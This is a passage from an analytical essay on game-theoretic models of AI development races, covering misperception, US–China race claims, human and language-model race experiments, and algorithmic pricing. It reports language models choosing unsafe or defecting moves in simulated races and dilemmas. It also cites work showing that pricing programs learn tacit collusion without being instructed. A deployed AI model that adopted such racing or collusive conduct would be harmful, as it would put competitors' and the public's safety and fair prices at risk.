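A third approach allows payoffs or growth rates to change. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses complex-systems research to sort structural risks into existing social causes, causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between AI and society. This approach can explain how AI might weaken trust or shift power in ways that change the rules under which firms compete. A fixed game or a replicator equation with constant growth rates cannot represent such changes.

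The classification doesn't predict how large a loop will be, or when it will overcome opposing forces. Kilian proposes scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight, which can reveal possibilities that a simple model leaves out. But a range of scenarios is hard to refute by observation unless someone attaches probabilities or thresholds to it.

In the growth example, the outcome depends on the direction and size of the feedback loop. If careless firms use their wealth to weaken regulation, and gain 0.1 percentage points of growth for every 1 per cent of the market they hold, they reach half of the market after about 42 periods, compared with 76 without the loop. If public opposition instead reduces their growth by the same amount, they grow no faster than careful firms once they hold 30 per cent of the market, and their share stops there.

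Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse and depict a society without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology as opening a door that people can choose to go through. Dafoe's account of competition suggests a reply, since people who decline a technology may lose out to those who adopt it.

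The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that states would depend less on their citizens. Jedlička is right that this doesn't show opposition will fail, but his historical examples also leave the question open. Answering it would require estimates of how strongly people react and how much that reaction slows careless firms.

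### Deciding which model to use

The choice depends mainly on what changes first, the conduct of existing firms or their shares of the market.

| What an observer sees | Model to start with |
|---|---|
| Firms cut precautions when a rival does, or when they expect it to | equilibrium |
| Firms keep their conduct while careless ones gain share | selection through growth |
| Firms copy whichever rival is doing best | selection through imitation |
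| Growth or public opposition changes the rules themselves | either model, with feedback added |

The Price equation, a general description of selection that Hendrycks also cites, offers a way to measure this. It splits a change in an industry's average conduct into a part due to changing shares and a part due to firms changing what they do:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Here qᵢ is firm i's share, zᵢ measures its care, z̄ is the industry average, and a prime marks the later value.

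Suppose two firms each have half of the market, and one spends 20 per cent of its research budget on safety while the other spends 10. The average, weighted by market share, is 15 per cent. Later, the more careful firm has 40 per cent of the market and spends 15 per cent on safety, while its rival has 60 per cent and spends 8. The average has fallen by 4.2 points, to 10.8. Changes in market share account for 1 point of the decline and changes in the firms' own spending for 3.2, so a model of how firms choose should explain most of it.

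This distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. If firms are changing their own conduct, agreements and penalties may change their decisions. If instead careless firms are growing faster, careful firms have little more to promise in an agreement, and a remedy has to remove the growth advantage, for example by charging firms for the risks they create or refusing licences to careless ones.

A careful firm that expects its rivals to outgrow it may cut precautions before it loses any market share. The Price equation would count this as a change in conduct, even though the threat of selection caused it. An equilibrium model can still represent the firm's decision by including the expected loss of market share in its payoff. To distinguish this case from an ordinary race, an analyst needs evidence of what the firm expected when it cut precautions.

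## Checking whether players act on real or believed payoffs

A firm that cuts precautions because it expects careless rivals to outgrow it may be wrong about those rivals, and a state that arms because it expects an attack may also be wrong. In most of the models so far, the players know the real payoffs, but people act on the game they think they are in. Two sides can therefore end up in a race that both would have avoided if they had understood each other.

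### How two peaceful states can end up racing

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to hold back or race, and both truly have these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. A therefore races if p is below one half, and the same rule applies to B's belief about A.

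Now suppose A wrongly thinks that B would get 5 from racing alone. The game A believes it is in looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, B does better by racing, whatever A does. A expects B to race and races too, because that gets it 1 instead of 0. If B makes the same mistake about A, both race and each gets 1 instead of 4. Each state knows its own preferences and is wrong about only one of the other's payoffs. Neither will discover the mistake by playing, because each sees the other do what it predicted.

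A can end up racing even when it thinks B is probably peaceful. If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be peaceful, but that even a peaceful B would be nervous enough to race one time in five, then p is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is low enough for A to race.

A may race even if it knows that B is peaceful, because it may think that B sees A as an aggressor and will race out of fear. Even if both states knew everything about each other's preferences, mutual racing would still be an equilibrium of the true game, and they could stay in it because each expected the other to keep racing. A race between peaceful states therefore does not prove that they have misread each other's aims.

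### Hypergames

In 1977, Bennett introduced a formal model, the "hypergame", for situations that players see differently. It has a separate description of the game for each player, rather than one that they all share. Each description covers who that player believes is involved, what those participants can do and how they rank the outcomes.

To solve the simplest kind of model in which players act on believed payoffs, a modeller finds the equilibrium of the game A believes it is playing and takes A's action from it, then does the same for B. The two actions together give the predicted outcome, which may surprise both players. The modeller then uses the true payoffs to check whether the players could have reached an outcome that was better for everyone. More elaborate models also include what A thinks B believes.

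*Perceptual Rationality* (2025) uses a similar approach for any number of players, each of whom plays the Nash equilibrium of the game they perceive. Even a symmetric game typically looks asymmetric to its players, because each sees the payoffs from a different position.

A modeller who can choose the players' beliefs freely can explain almost any behaviour, so the evidence for a belief must come from something other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Specifying what the belief is about also helps, since a player can be wrong about what a rival wants, how much progress the rival has made, or what the race is worth.

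### Mistakes about what the rival wants

Researchers have studied this kind of mistake most closely in the nuclear arms race, which game theorists usually modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the US Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both governments' declarations. The results suggested that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that both were mistaken, which Plous called a "perceptual dilemma".

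Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defines a perceptual dilemma by three conditions. Each side most prefers mutual arms reductions, least prefers disarming while the other arms, and thinks the other would most like to arm alone. The example above meets all three. The article also reports a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. Plous accepts that the superpowers' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argues that the perceptual dilemma had since become the better model.

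This evidence is indirect. A senator has little reason to tell a researcher that he would like the United States to arm while the Soviet Union disarms. The Soviet answers came from substitutes, and Australian and Israeli politicians had no special access to either government's aims. In another Australian survey, which covered federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, the army and peace groups, respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. They may have been right, or they may have shared the superpowers' misperception, so the result doesn't refute Plous.

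Whether such a mistake lasts may depend on who knows about it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) analyses repeated security dilemmas and finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict. If B knows that A misread its last move, B can understand A's retaliation as a response to that move, which would otherwise look unprovoked. When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China saw a major escalation. An American who didn't know how the visit looked from Beijing would easily mistake China's reaction for aggression.

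### Mistakes about the rival's progress

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two cases of this kind. One is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts feared that the Soviet Union would use its supposed lead in long-range missiles for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Soviet Union was actually far behind. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their dissent had little influence, and the government kept the real figures secret for years. A hypergame that gives "the United States" a single belief would leave out this disagreement, so it couldn't be used to study why the wrong estimate prevailed.

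Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence could have delayed the deployment of these missiles, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1967. The mistake may explain the urgency of the early build-up, but not why it continued. American leaders may still have feared what the Soviet Union wanted or would build next, or they may have preferred a large lead for its own sake.

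The other case is the German atomic bomb. Fear of it was the main motive for most of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first. In June 1942, though, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The Americans were therefore racing alone. Belfield and Ruhl add that without the American crash programme, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly, so the effort to beat Germany helped to start a race with the Soviet Union.

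They nevertheless think the scientists were right to push for the project given what they knew in 1942, and a simple insurance calculation supports this view. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have meant a loss of 100 for the Allies, and building an American bomb would have prevented it at a loss of 5, building was worthwhile at any chance of a German bomb above 5 per cent. A reasonable belief can still be wrong, so calling a race mistaken should mean that the players would have chosen differently if they had known the facts, not that they should have known them.

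Rivals may find AI harder to assess than missiles, because inspectors can't count software in satellite images. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might then spend heavily trying to copy something impossible. If AI makes each state less sure what its rival is doing, it can push confidence below one half without changing any payoff, which is one way claim (c) could be true.

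### Mistakes about the prize or the danger

A player can also be wrong about its own payoffs. In 1939 and 1940, for example, scientists disagreed enormously about how much uranium a bomb would need. A government that believed the highest estimates would have seen no usable weapon to race for, while one that believed the lowest would have thought many countries could build a bomb.

The earlier two-action race between developers shows the effect of such an error. Each developer lost nine times the prize in a disaster, and the game was a stag hunt if racing carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster and a prisoner's dilemma if the risk was 2 per cent. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent but both developers believe it is 2. Each expects a payoff of 8 from going Fast alone and 3.1 if both go Fast. So both go Fast, and each one's true expected payoff is −4.5.

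Reassurance about the rival's plans can't help these developers while they hold this belief, because each would go Fast even if it were certain that the other wouldn't. They need evidence about the danger, which either one could gather without learning anything about its rival. If the true risk were 2 per cent and both believed it was 10, the error might protect them by leading both to play Safe, and an accurate study could start the race.

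### Whether the United States and China are racing

An "AI race" between the United States and China may mean a competition to sell AI, to use it in their armed forces, or to reach AGI first and gain a decisive advantage from it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and much of the dispute concerns only the race to AGI.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of a real one, such as a stronger incentive to cut corners. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes. Research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

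Whether rhetoric about a race can be self-fulfilling depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt above, if a year of speeches about winning lowers each state's confidence that the other will hold back from 60 to 45 per cent, both will race. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, since both would race anyway. So anyone who says that rhetoric could cause the race is assuming something close to a stag hunt, unless they think rhetoric changes the payoffs, for instance by making restraint politically damaging.

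Some of those promoting the story of an AI race with China gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies pressing the theme in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay opposing safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. An article on Lawfare reports similar arguments in the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, where one lobbyist claimed that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. The speakers' interest in light regulation is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't make those claims false.

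The White House titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the Race", while the "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued that August concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services. This contrast fits an article in The Wire China that calls the story of an escalating US–China race to AGI powerful but misleading. Yet a month after the Chinese plan, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. A government can also promote everyday uses of AI and still want the most advanced systems, so AI Plus is only weak evidence that China isn't trying to reach AGI first.

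The case that the race is real rests on rivalry and on the value of a lead. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Aschenbrenner as a proponent of the position it opposes. He predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and he warns that China is still in contention. Wohlstetter (1974), a strategist sceptical of most talk about arms races, argued more generally that a country that builds up its defences is recognizing serious differences with others, whose goals may really be incompatible with its own. If this is true of two states, understanding each other better could confirm their fears.

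Critics dispute the claim about first-mover gains. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. The Lawfare article argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, because rivals quickly copy and distil each other's work. Leaks weaken the case for a prisoner's dilemma because they reduce what a state gains by racing alone. The lack of a finish line matters less, because racing can still be an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where nobody ever wins for good.

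In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up, if it reached AGI a year or two earlier. China might be behind only because it wasn't racing until the American effort provoked it. A supporter without an answer hasn't shown that racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and that comparison distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

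Belfield and Ruhl compared warnings of an "AI gap" with the missile gap, pointing to the lead that the United States and its allies held in semiconductors, research and talent in 2022. Even if that lead persists, it shows how far each side has progressed, not what each side wants. A laggard may be racing hard, and a leader can't infer from confidence in its own position whether the laggard would accept a pause.

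### What accurate information would change

Accurate, believable information should be able to end a race caused by mistaken beliefs, but not one in which both sides truly prefer to race whatever the other does. The table applies this distinction to the cases above.

| True game | What the players believe | Likely effect of accurate information |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | the rival wants to race alone | restraint becomes possible |
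| Stag hunt | the rival is far ahead or already racing | restraint becomes possible |
| Stag hunt | the danger is small | restraint becomes possible if they also trust each other |
| Prisoner's dilemma | the truth | the race continues |
| Prisoner's dilemma | the danger is large | a race may begin |

Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this prediction in an experiment. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against an opponent that either kept to the status quo or took disarmament initiatives. When the opponent kept to the status quo, participants competed in both games. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma, as expected if some of the competition there came from a mistake that the opponent's conduct could correct.

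In his 1993 article, Plous recommends that a state try a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit, which caps how much the state can lose. Suppose the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 runs for ten rounds and both states are racing. A state that holds back for two rounds gives up 1 in each. If this persuades its rival, it gains 3 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a net gain of 22. If not, it loses 2 and goes back to racing. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2/24, or about 8 per cent. The calculation fails if two rounds are enough for the rival to gain a permanent advantage, which is what people who expect a decisive lead from AGI fear.

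A race that survives good information isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, because the players may not have believed what they learned. In an article on misperception, Jervis argues from psychology and history that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. Suppose A thinks B is only 30 per cent likely to be peaceful, and B then cancels a project. If a peaceful state would do this 80 per cent of the time and a hostile one 20 per cent of the time, A should raise its estimate to

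(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent

which could be enough for A to hold back. But if A suspects a trick, and thinks a hostile state would cancel the project 60 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 36 per cent. The same act leaves A racing.

The gesture therefore has to be one that a hostile state would be reluctant to imitate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed formally that peaceful states can build trust this way even when they start with little. They cooperate first where the stakes are low, but still high enough for the gesture to mean something. A later experiment confirmed that the mechanism works, though its effects were much smaller than the theory predicts.

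A player who strikes first out of fear can also look greedy from outside. *War or Peace?* reports two experiments on relations between rival great powers. People who saw those relations as zero-sum were more willing to strike first against citizens of the rival country. The strikes were mainly defensive, even between groups with a history of hostility, such as Chinese and Japanese participants. The participants were ordinary people, not heads of government, but the result is a reason not to infer from a pre-emptive move that the player wanted to dominate.

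### Why public statements are weak evidence

The same calculation shows why it is hard to learn a player's payoffs from what it says. If peaceful and hostile states are equally likely to say they want an agreement, the statement leaves A's estimate at 30 per cent. Threats can be equally uninformative. A leader who promises to win a race may be trying to please voters, raise money or frighten a rival into giving up, and would say much the same thing whether the game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

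The disarmament talks of the mid-1950s show that a country's public position can differ greatly from its real one. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, so they looked like two rivals trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista used declassified American documents to argue that the United States didn't favour an agreement at the time. If it preferred continued arming to the treaty it was negotiating, then the game was closer to deadlock on the American side, and neither Soviet reassurance nor better verification would have produced a deal.

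Historians had to wait for those documents. Someone judging the AI race today has to rely more on whether a government gives something up, for example by accepting inspections that would expose a secret project or turning down a lead it could have had. A state that intends to race loses far more by admitting inspectors than one that doesn't, so its decision about inspections is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches are.

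## Testing race models with people and language models

Observers of the real AI race have to infer the players' payoffs from what they say and do, but an experimenter can set the payoffs. Laboratory experiments are therefore a good way to test whether people respond to known payoffs as a model predicts, but they can't show whether those payoffs match the ones AI developers face. If participants cut corners when told that doing so carries a 10 per cent risk, researchers learn how people behave at that level of risk, but nothing about how risky AI is.

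### A race between strangers

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which puts people into a version of the evolutionary race model described earlier. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount, with the row player's payoff first:

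| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

However, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

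Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, starting from the second round.

### What the experiment found

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their study by publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Preregistration stops researchers from presenting a pattern they noticed later as one they had predicted. They expected people to play Safe more often with a cap of 90 per cent than with a cap of 60 per cent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis.

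| Result (from the second round) | Estimate | p-value | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe play, 90% cap against 60% | 56% in both groups | 1.00 | yes |
| Attitude to risk | −0.045 | 0.15 | yes |
| Unsafe play, 10% cap against 60% | 64% against 56% | 0.049 | no |
| Unsafe play, 10% cap against 90% | 64% against 56% | 0.049 | no |
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 | no |
| Each step ahead, after both played Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 | no |
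| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | under 0.1 | no |

The decimal estimates are changes in the log-odds of playing Unsafe. For someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.607 raises that probability to about 65 per cent, and being one step behind raises it to about 57 per cent.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that the first participants didn't behave as the original model predicted. About 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups, so the difference in Unsafe play may partly reflect who took part. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the cap has no significant effect.

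The response to the rival's last move is the strongest exploratory result, but its size depends on the method. The preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, gives a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may come from lasting differences between pairs. But since strangers were paired at random, those differences could arise from partners influencing each other, so neither estimate is clearly the right one. An experiment with a computer rival whose moves were fixed in advance would separate the two explanations.

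The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played Safe. For a participant who has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same regression gives −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Without the control for the first move, the original coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

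### Which game the participants were playing

A single round is deadlock, so both players prefer mutual Unsafe play to mutual Safe play. The prize and the setback change the payoffs over the whole race. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual Unsafe play is therefore worse only if the cap is above about 13 per cent.

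| Cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt |

On this comparison, the 10 per cent group faced no dilemma. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only for caps between 13 and 51 per cent, and no group in the experiment had a cap in that range.

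The groups in the two stag hunts played Unsafe equally often, although the table also gives a reason to expect a large difference between them. At the 60 per cent cap, a player choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe should choose Safe only if at least 68 per cent confident that the rival will too. At the 90 per cent cap, 3 per cent confidence is enough.

Participants could mix Safe and Unsafe moves, though. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent cap, making that one move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Some Unsafe play was therefore sensible even at the highest cap.

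The winner could also expect to earn less than the loser. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other does so from the second round, then with a 90 per cent cap the winner expects 11.8, while the loser keeps 16.6 for certain. A player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 more per round, so participants who fell behind had a financial reason to choose it even if they felt no fear or pressure.

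In the experiment, a setback harms only the player who took the risk, whereas in most of the race models in earlier sections a disaster harms every competitor. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when a rival's carelessness could ruin them too. It also can't show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group working alone for the same rewards.

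### Fitting the evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which players copy successful strategies. It has four: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. A player using strategy B switches to A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where f is a strategy's expected payoff and β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. Players also occasionally switch at random.

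In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that, with strong selection (β = 2), the model predicts Unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three caps. The participants' rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. The predicted drop between the second and third caps didn't happen, and the sample was large enough to rule out a drop of similar size.

The best fit has β = 0.01 and more random switching. At this β, a player comparing two strategies whose payoffs differ by 10 units chooses the better one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Small advantages can still add up over many comparisons, but the fitted model no longer predicts a sharp change. The fit also uses only three median rates, and the researchers chose the model's strategies after studying the same data. The fit shows that noisy imitation could produce the results, which is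 much weaker evidence than predicting them in advance.

### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues compared 340 of the human players with seven language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 sequences of moves per model. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54 per cent. The rate was lower for GPT-5-nano (17 per cent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent), and higher for three Gemini models (73 to 83 per cent).

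For five of the models, the study also reports Unsafe rates over the whole race at each cap, based on ten races per figure:

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

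The Gemini models responded to the cap in the direction implied by the payoffs, but much less sharply than the evolutionary model predicts. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. The two small GPT models hardly responded.

People and language models can have similar averages but behave differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Running one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting many people.

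It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. The main seven may have done much better, but their moves alone don't show whether they did.

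### One-shot dilemmas in GT-HarmBench

Cobben and colleagues, who sorted AI risks into games as described earlier, turned those risks into 1,535 short scenarios and gave them to 15 language models. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Each model chose separately for each side. The newest models dated from around the end of 2025.

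Overall, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 per cent of the time. The three games most relevant to races gave these averages:

| Game | Scenarios | Best combined outcome | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 32% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 13% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 76% |

In the stag hunt, the best outcome is also an equilibrium, so the columns overlap. They don't overlap in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the best outcome but not an equilibrium. On average, mutual cooperation was still more common there than mutual defection, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98 per cent of these scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

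The wording mattered as much as the payoffs. When the researchers gave the models only the payoffs, without the stories, the models reached the equilibrium in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. The standard prediction therefore looks almost right when tested with bare payoffs but wrong when tested with stories.

Six of the models were also tested on versions with an added promise, contract, payment, penalty or mediator. A mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But the prompt simply told the model that a respected mediator recommended a particular action, and that action led to a good outcome, so part of the gain may come from the models' willingness to follow advice.

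Reassurance made crashes more common in chicken. Crashes, in which both sides press ahead, rose from 6 to 26 per cent when each side heard that the other had promised to hold back, and to 38 per cent when each heard that a contract bound the other to do so. This is expected from the payoffs, since the best reply to a rival who holds back is to press ahead.

### When a model decides for someone else

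A company might ask a language model to advise on a release date or set a safety budget. These studies offer some evidence about what the model would choose, but the payoffs in the prompt belong to a fictional company or minister. The model gains and loses nothing, so a cooperative answer doesn't show that it would accept a loss of its own, and a selfish answer may only mean that it was answering on behalf of the company or minister.

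Instructions can also override a model's default behavior. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company executive's attitude to risk, on a six-level scale. Changing the description from most cautious to most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, two of which were outside the main comparison. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play.

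Delegation may therefore move the dilemma to the choice of adviser. If a company in a prisoner's dilemma chooses between an adviser that always cooperates and one that always defects, it faces the same payoffs as if it made the decision itself, so it gains by choosing the one that defects. A model's cooperative default would protect against a race only if companies couldn't easily change it or switch to another model.

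Results also depend on whether rivals use the same model. When Cobben and colleagues paired the recorded choices of different models, the share of prisoner's dilemmas ending in the best outcome was 13 percentage points lower than when each model faced itself. The most cooperative models lost the most, because they met defectors. Tests in which a model plays only against copies of itself may therefore make delegation look safer than it would be in a mixed market.

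### What has been tested

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Players respond to a rival's last move | supported among people, but only in exploratory analysis |
| Players who are behind take more risks | mixed, and the experiment's rules reward it |
| A higher private risk makes players more careful | unclear among people, supported for some language models |
| Unsafe play collapses at the highest cap | contradicted among people |
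| Both sides defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | mostly true of language models given bare numbers, often false when they are given a story |
| More competitors make a race less safe | untested with people, no consistent pattern in two language models |
| Hiding capabilities changes how much risk players take | untested, since all players saw each other's progress |
| A danger shared by all can fail to restrain a race | untested |

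The result on the number of competitors comes from races among three, four or five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

Researchers could test shared danger by changing one rule of the human experiment, so that a single setback wiped out both players' earnings. Playing Safe would no longer protect a player from a reckless rival. For players choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe, the confidence needed to play Safe would rise from 3 to 12 per cent at the highest cap, and from 68 to 71 per cent at the middle one. If people respond to payoffs as the race models assume, they should play Safe somewhat less often than under private risk, even though a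 setback would hurt both players.

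## Testing against algorithmic pricing

Pricing software provides evidence from real markets, unlike laboratory races. Only some sellers use it, and many prices are public, so researchers can estimate how an equilibrium changed after sellers adopted the software.

In a simple pricing game, two sellers have no costs, and a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units. Its best reply is to charge (12 + r)/4. If both charge 4, each is playing a best reply and earns 32. If both charge 6, the price that maximizes their joint profit, each earns 36. But a seller that charges 4 while its rival charges 6 earns 40 and leaves the rival 24, so a choice between these two prices is a prisoner's dilemma.

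Repeated play could keep the price at 6, as it can restrain an arms race. A firm that cuts its price gains 4 immediately but loses 4 in each later period in which both firms charge 4. Two periods of retaliation therefore deter a cut if δ + δ² ≥ 1, where δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. This requires δ to be at least 0.62.

Software affects how long a period lasts. Suppose a seller values next year's profit 40 per cent as much as this year's. If rivals revise their prices once a year, δ is 0.4 and no length of retaliation is enough to deter a price cut. If they revise them monthly, δ is 0.93. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) makes the same point about algorithms, which can detect a price cut and respond before the cheater has earned much from it. Faster repricing can therefore create a high-price equilibrium that did not exist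 before. But charging 4 remains an equilibrium, so we need evidence to tell whether sellers actually reach the high price.

### How two programs learn to punish a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. They could not communicate, started with no information about the market, and were not instructed to collude.

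Each program keeps a table of estimates. With 15 possible prices for each seller, there are 225 combinations of last period's prices, and the table has a row for each. Its 15 columns are the prices the program could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. In every period, the program does three things:

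1. It finds the row for last period's prices and usually charges the price with the highest estimate.
2. Sometimes it charges a random price instead, to explore. In the paper's main setting, the chance of this starts at 100 per cent and falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's price, and updates the cell it has just used:

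new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new row)

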